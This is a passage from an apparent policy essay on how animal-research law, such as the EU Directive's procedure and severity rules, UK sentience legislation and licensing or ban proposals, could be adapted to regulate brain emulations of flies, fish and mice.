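| Stage | Scanned fish was over five days old | Whole-brain rule | Strict look-ahead | Broad look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of 52 neuron types | No: not a scan of one fish | No | No | Covered |
| Eye-movement circuit from the six-day-old's map | Covered | No | No | Covered |
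| Circuit altered so that the finished fish has seizures | Covered | No | Covered | Covered |
| Body with a few circuits | Covered | No | No | Covered |
| Whole brain, no body or plasticity | Covered | Covered | Not needed | Not needed |
| Whole brain with body and plasticity | Covered | Covered | Not needed | Not needed |

The age rule applies too early, since it treats a simulation of 2.4% of a brain like a simulation of a whole one. The whole-brain rule applies at a more sensible point, but by then the team has made most of its design choices and may need only one command to run the model.

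### Would early coverage burden harmless work?

Modellers could fairly object that the broad rule regulates what they plan to build, even if they never build it. OpenWorm set out to simulate a whole worm and never finished, yet the rule would have covered its volunteers from the beginning. Researchers would soon avoid the rule by leaving the final step out of their grant applications. The 52-node network was built for efficient computing, and it is hard to see whom a review of it would protect.

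The objection is strong against requiring a full licence at the start, but much weaker against requiring a short notice of when the team expects to run a whole brain, followed by a review before that happens. The real 52-node network would need no notice unless its makers planned to turn it into a complete fish. Early notice would also let reviewers ask about the pain system while it was still easy to leave out. Birch defends a related idea, the run-ahead principle, under which precautions should reflect where a technology may credibly lead as well as what it can do now.

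Some teams would still hide their plans or change them halfway through. The whole-brain rule would therefore have to stay alongside the notice, so that a team that never declared its plans would still need a review before running the complete fish simulation.

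## What crossing the line sets in motion, and how the line is revised

European law protects laboratory mice, but scientists with permission can still legally hurt them. Crossing the species line in research law usually leads to oversight and seldom to a ban. If a regulator copied this arrangement for brain emulations, the main effect would be that researchers had to apply for permission.

### From the needle to the licence

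The European Union's Directive regulates "procedures", meaning any scientific or educational use of an animal that may cause it at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as a properly inserted needle. Injecting a mouse is a procedure, while filming it in its cage normally isn't. Anaesthetising the mouse doesn't exempt the experiment, even if the anaesthetic works perfectly.

Researchers may carry out procedures only as part of an authorised project:

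1. They apply to a national authority, stating how many animals they need, of which species, and how they will relieve pain.
2. The authority checks that they will replace live animals where possible, use as few as possible and refine their methods to cause the least suffering. It also gives each procedure a severity class.
3. It makes a harm-benefit assessment, which asks whether the expected results justify the animals' suffering.
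4. It decides within 40 working days, or 55 for a complex project. An authorisation lasts at most five years.
5. While the work goes on, inspectors visit at least a third of laboratories each year, sometimes without warning.
6. If the project involved severe procedures or primates, the authority later compares the harm with what the researchers achieved.

The Directive also bans experiments on great apes and experiments that cause severe pain that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve. A national government can provisionally lift either ban in exceptional circumstances, but the European Commission must then approve or reverse the decision.

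The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022) lists the animals it covers but places no duty on laboratories. When the Animal Sentience Committee reports on a policy, a minister must put a response before Parliament within three months, not counting long recesses, but doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. If Parliament added emulated mice to the list, the committee could criticise a minister for funding a brain-emulation centre, but the centre could carry on as before.

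### What counts as a procedure on an emulation?

A regulator could apply the needle-prick threshold to emulations fairly directly. Researchers would measure how strongly a needle prick drives the nociceptors of a living mouse. Any input that drove an emulated mouse's nociceptors at least as strongly would count as a procedure. Simulating a burnt paw would need authorisation, but letting the emulation explore a virtual box would not.

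This measure would miss suffering that doesn't begin with an injury. An emulated mouse brain without a body might be in distress because it gets no signals from a heart or lungs, even if nobody has stimulated its pain neurons. The Directive's definition of a procedure includes creating a genetically modified line of animals that is liable to suffer, whatever anyone does to those animals later. By the same reasoning, starting an emulation in a state likely to distress it would itself be a procedure.

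In the Directive, the words "may cause" allow for doubt about how much an animal will suffer, since the law already assumes that it can. With an emulation, the larger doubt is whether it can suffer at all, and an inspector can't settle that for every proposed experiment. It would be more practical to assume sentience when deciding whether an experiment is a procedure, and to allow for the doubt later, when weighing the harm against the benefits.

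The Directive applies only to science and education, and the same limit would leave a gap for brain emulations. Somebody who torments a pet mouse for fun isn't carrying out a procedure, but cruelty laws still apply. No equivalent laws protect software. The hobbyists who had simulated flies playing video games were mostly not doing research, so a rule copied from the Directive might not apply to them even if it covered flies.

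### Copies, speed and severity

The examples for living animals in this table come from the Directive. The counterparts are illustrations.

| Severity class | Living animal | Emulated mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | An operation under general anaesthesia from which the animal never wakes | The team simulates anaesthesia throughout, then deletes the run |
| Mild | A briefly painful stimulus that the animal can avoid | An uncomfortably hot patch of virtual floor that the mouse can step off |
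| Moderate | A stimulus that the animal tries and fails to escape, causing moderate distress | The same hot floor with no way off |
| Severe | Inescapable electric shocks, for example to make the animal give up trying to escape | Simulated shocks with the same purpose |

These distinctions transfer quite well, because an inspector can read the code to find out whether the simulated mouse has a way out.

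Accounting for numbers is harder. The severity class depends on what one animal is likely to experience, so an experiment that causes mild pain to ten thousand mice is still classed as "mild". The number of animals matters in the harm-benefit assessment and under the duty to use as few as possible. For emulations, researchers should report the number of runs, because a team that stores one mouse as a file, loads it a thousand times and hurts the mouse each time may have caused a thousand episodes of pain.

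The Directive normally allows an animal to be used again if the earlier procedure was no worse than moderate and the animal's health and well-being have been "fully restored". An emulation loaded from a backup would always meet the second condition, so the rule would hardly limit repeated use.

Two runs with exactly the same inputs may be one experience computed twice. This would rarely matter in practice, because an exact repeat gives the same result and researchers have little reason to run one except to check their software.

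Speed also changes the total:

simulated hours = number of runs × speed relative to a living brain × hours on the clock

A thousand runs at 100 times normal speed for one day would add up to 2.4 million simulated hours, or about 270 years. Speed can also change the severity class. In the Directive's examples, keeping an animal in a metabolic cage, a small cage for collecting its waste, is mild if the restraint lasts less than 24 hours, and moderate if the animal is moderately restricted for up to five days. At 100 times normal speed, an emulated mouse would spend more than four days in the cage during one hour of real time. An application form for emulations should therefore have a field for simulated time.

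One of the Directive's harsher duties is to kill an animal that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain after a procedure. This duty would be easier to meet with an emulation, because researchers could pause the emulation and decide later whether to repair or delete it.

### Would switching off the pain circuits be refinement?

Refinement means changing an experiment to cause as little suffering as possible. If a team is studying how mice navigate a maze, the emulation may not need to feel pain, and silencing its nociceptors would be much like giving it a local anaesthetic. The Directive generally requires anaesthesia or pain relief but makes an exception when these would defeat the purpose of the experiment. A team testing simulated painkillers could use this exception to leave the pain circuits on.

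A reviewer would have to check exactly what the team had switched off. The Directive forbids giving animals a drug that stops them from showing pain unless they also receive adequate anaesthesia or pain relief, because a paralysed mouse can't squeal however much it hurts. Cutting an emulated brain's connections to its muscles would likewise make the emulation look calm while leaving its pain circuits as active as before.

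Silencing an emulation's nociceptors does not affect fear or hunger, and it makes the copy less faithful, which could spoil the results. The change is also easy to undo, since anyone with the earlier file can load it. These are good reasons to keep such an emulation under review, but silencing the nociceptors would still be worth doing if the experiment didn't need them.

### Replacing mice with emulations

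The duty to replace live animals could push researchers towards the emulations that a tripwire restricts. An emulation must be faithful to replace a mouse in an experiment, and faithful emulations are also the most likely to feel something. A laboratory might then have to use an emulation under one law but be unable to get a licence for it under another. If the licence were available but took much longer to get than permission to use mice, the laboratory would have a reason to argue that the emulation wasn't scientifically good enough.

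British policy is adding to the pressure. In the Hansard debate *Draft Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), Home Office minister Sarah Jones told MPs that the government wants to replace animal testing "in all but exceptional circumstances". The government has committed £75 million to developing and testing alternatives. A good brain emulation would fit this aim, though none of the measures Jones listed concerns emulation.

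Emulations would probably not become compulsory without some warning. The Directive's firmest prohibition on using live animals applies only when EU legislation recognises another method, and official acceptance can be slow. According to the Animals in Science Committee's *Minutes of the 50th Meeting* (2026), one member noted that an alternative to skin-irritation tests on live animals had been validated internationally 16 years earlier. Britain's deadline for phasing out the animal test was the end of 2026.

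The Directive already contains a rule that could resolve the conflict. When several procedures would give satisfactory results, researchers must favour those that use the fewest animals, involve the animals least able to suffer, and cause the least pain. A regulator could include emulations in this comparison, with one reviewer considering both the mice and the software.

The comparison wouldn't always favour the software. Under the invented figures used earlier for a faithful mouse model, the emulation is 32% as likely to be sentient as the mouse. If its pain would be as bad as the mouse's, the expected harm is lower only when the team uses fewer than about three runs for each mouse it replaces:

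1 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 3.1

Replacing 500 mice with 5,000 runs would therefore roughly triple the expected harm. For someone who shares most of Seth's doubts and puts the chance that organisation is enough at 1% instead of 40%, the break-even point would be 125 runs per mouse. Extra runs cost very little, so a project could pass the lower break-even point in an afternoon.

### Does licensing work?

Birch favours licensing. He proposes it for any company whose work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate. To get a licence, a company would sign up to a code of good practice and, if necessary, help pay for writing it. He suggests that the code should require:

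- a rationale explaining how the benefits might balance the risks
- an independent panel to evaluate it
- immediate publication of any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals
- openness about how many sentience candidates the work produces, and of what type

The case for acting early comes from Birch's run-ahead principle. He worries that a sentient system could appear before society has discussed what to do about it, as the atomic bomb did for everyone outside the Manhattan Project. The principle doesn't determine how strict the rules should be, and it depends on forecasts, which have a poor record in this field. For example, the worm emulation that Dalrymple expected by 2020 still doesn't exist. This is a reason to keep early rules light, since an unnecessary notification does far less damage than an unnecessary ban.

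Critics of animal research doubt that licensing works well even for animals. Egan's petition, *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation*, complains that British oversight relies heavily on laboratories reporting their own breaches, and that no breach of the 1986 Act has led to a fine or prosecution in ten years. The lack of penalties could mean that laboratories mostly obey the law or that regulators are reluctant to punish them. Duncan-Jordan (2026) objects in *Toxicity testing on animals*, a motion signed by 45 MPs, that officials approve some general testing licences without knowing which substances the laboratory will test. A licence simply to "run a mouse emulation for drug research" would have the same fault.

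Chomanski has broader doubts because emulations are extremely vulnerable. Whoever controls the computer controls their whole world. He imagines stray kittens and puppies that will die unless a genie gives them to willing families. Whether the genie should do this depends on how the families are likely to treat the animals. It should if people are perfectly just, but not if they enjoy cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, so the ethics of making emulations depends heavily on institutions.

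Chomanski accepts that licensing, monitoring and punishment might help, but points out that the people who carry them out are as imperfect as the scientists. Interest groups could influence who gets a licence. There is little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects, partly because nobody has agreed on how to measure that protection. He also cites complaints that officials underenforce the US Animal Welfare Act.

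For emulated people, Chomanski would rather have competing companies sell them protection. An emulated mouse can't hire a company, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. Laboratories would then have to worry about lawsuits as well as an overworked inspector. He recognizes that this would give the people suing a financial interest in abuse, and suggests that liability insurers might help control it.

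Proof is a bigger difficulty. A licensing panel can act on a realistic possibility of suffering, but someone claiming damages would normally have to show that the emulation had probably been harmed, which nobody knows how to do. Lawsuits would work better for enforcing licensing, because computer records can prove that a company ran a whole mouse brain emulation without permission, and the court would not need a theory of consciousness.

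Borrowing the level of protection from animal law can also go wrong. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed giving possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch replies that in a country where laboratory rats have no protection, equal treatment would give the AI none either.

### A ban until 2050

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to stop the research before it reaches that point. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and became frustrated that colleagues dismissed long-term risks as science fiction. In a passage that Birch quotes, he calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness, or "indirectly and knowingly risks" it. He fears a "suffering explosion", in which people create enormous numbers of suffering minds, perhaps without realising it.

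The best case for a ban is Birch's comparison with chicken farming. In the 1950s, governments could have stopped companies from breeding extremely fast-growing chickens and keeping them in huge sheds. Stopping them now would mean dismantling an industry. Brain emulation is still at the earlier stage, with few researchers and, as Birch notes, little obvious commercial value.

He still thinks a ban may go too far. Nobody knows which AI research risks creating sentience, so a ban could cover almost the whole industry or miss the systems that might be sentient. The word "knowingly" would also excuse researchers who had never considered the risk, much as it would excuse a drunk driver who sincerely believed he was driving safely.

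Scope is a much smaller problem for brain emulation than for AI in general. "Neuron-by-neuron emulation of any animal that is a sentience candidate" is a reasonably clear category, and Birch counts it among the clear pathways to artificial sentience. The stronger objection is that a ban until 2050 could prolong experiments on mice, which almost certainly suffer, to prevent suffering that may be impossible in software. Chomanski adds that outlawing emulations could create a black market run by unscrupulous people.

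A narrower ban avoids much of this. For lab-grown brain tissue, Birch suggests that a time-limited ban could cover only the type that had become a sentience candidate. A regulator could similarly forbid the severe class of experiments on faithful emulations and license the rest, as the Directive does with animal experiments that cause severe, lasting pain that nobody can relieve. Researchers would currently lose little, since no model is yet faithful enough to fall under the ban.

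### Five years without a licence for crabs

Any list of covered systems will need revising, and the recent history of decapods in Britain is discouraging. In 2021 the LSE review found strong evidence that true crabs are sentient. It recommended bringing crustaceans under the 1986 Act, according to Cruelty Free International's *We welcome finding of government-commissioned report that crustaceans can feel pain*. The Sentience Act became law on 28 April 2022 with decapods on its list, but their position in laboratories did not change.

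The government then asked for more evidence on how much decapod research takes place in Britain and how scientists do it, according to the British Pharmacological Society's *Call for evidence on the use of decapod crustaceans in research*. Cefas, the government's marine science agency, responded in 2023. In its *Annual statistics for regulated scientific procedures performed on protected animals 2025*, Cefas promises to provide figures on its own decapod research if the Act is extended to decapods.

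In January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee said that, because of the delay, a scientist can cause a lobster pain and lasting harm without a licence, a harm-benefit assessment, ethical review or adequate training. No code of practice covers how to house or kill the animal.

In a letter of 6 March, the Home Office told the Animals in Science Committee, which advises the government on laboratory animals, that ministers had chosen a "phased approach" to regulating decapods (Reynolds, 2026, *Regulation of decapods*). It begins with industry-led welfare standards, voluntary reporting and training. Later phases would fill gaps in the guidance and perhaps bring in technical advice. Ministers would consider making decapods protected animals only after that. The letter gives no dates for these steps.

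There is a reasonable case for phases, because inspectors who know nothing about crabs would judge experiments on them poorly, and voluntary standards can start before Parliament acts. But at the Animals in Science Committee's meeting three days later, one member thought cooperation with researchers could shorten the timetable. Jones (2026) repeated the plan in *Animal Experiments*, a written answer of 4 June, without adding a date.

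By late November, decapods were still outside laboratory law. In *Open Letter to the UK Govenment* (Veit, 2026), 126 academics and professionals, including Crump of the LSE team, asked ministers to bring the other laws into line with the Sentience Act. They also pointed out that no standing process exists for deciding when new evidence, such as that on insects, should lead to a formal review.

Fly brain modelling moved much faster over the second half of the same period:

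| Date | Decapods in Britain | Fly brain modelling |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | LSE review | |
| 2022 | Sentience Act lists decapods | |
| 2023 | Home Office gathers evidence | |
| 2024 | No legal protection in laboratories | A model of the brain runs, without a body |
| March 2026 | Home Office announces phases, with no date for protection | Eon shows a brain model linked to a virtual body |
| September 2026 | No legal protection in laboratories | Researchers publish the map of a male's whole central nervous system |
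| November 2026 | 126 signatories ask for consistent protection | Janelia presents a nerve-cord model linked to 96 leg muscles |

The comparison is a little unfair, because building software is easier than changing a law that affects existing laboratories. These advances also do not show that simulated flies are close to feeling anything. But in about two years the models gained a body and then a nerve cord, both of which matter to the eight criteria. A regulator who took five years over each revision would be assessing models that their makers had long since replaced.

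### What a workable tripwire needs

Part of the problem with decapods is that responsibility is spread across two government departments and several committees. At the March meeting, a member had to ask how the Animals in Science Committee and the Animal Sentience Committee were related. The Animal Welfare Committee (2026) plans a separate review of the welfare of decapods caught and handled in the supply chain, but its November workplan lists the review among projects for later. Any rule that triggers a review of emulations should name one reviewer with a duty to decide whether a new kind of model needs oversight. Others could advise, but the named reviewer would be accountable for any delay.

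The reviewer also needs a deadline for reaching a decision. The law already sets deadlines for narrower decisions, such as 40 working days for a project under the Directive and three months for a minister's reply under the Sentience Act. A deadline for review alone is not enough. The Directive required the Commission to review it by November 2017, but to propose amendments only "where appropriate". A better rule would also state what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. For example, the model could become subject to notification until the reviewer decided.

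The reviewer's decision then has to take effect without a new Act each time. That requires a power to add systems, because no existing power covers software. The power isn't sufficient by itself, since ministers could have used their existing power to add decapods to the 1986 Act at any time since the LSE review, but they haven't. The Directive's annexes are a useful model. They hold technical lists, such as the species that laboratories must breed specially for research. The Commission can amend most of these itself, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have two months to object. A list of covered emulations could go in a similar annex.

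The same power should also allow removals. The power in the Sentience Act only adds animals, which is tolerable when evidence about a species builds up slowly. A reviewer acting quickly on software will sometimes list a model that turns out to be harmless, and will be more willing to act if the mistake is easy to correct.

If such a rule had covered flies in 2024, the makers of the first running brain model would have notified the reviewer. The reviewer would have found fixed connections, no body and no criterion met with high confidence. It could then have cleared the model within 40 working days, on condition that anyone who gave the model a body sent a new notice. Eon would have had to send that notice before its fly first walked.
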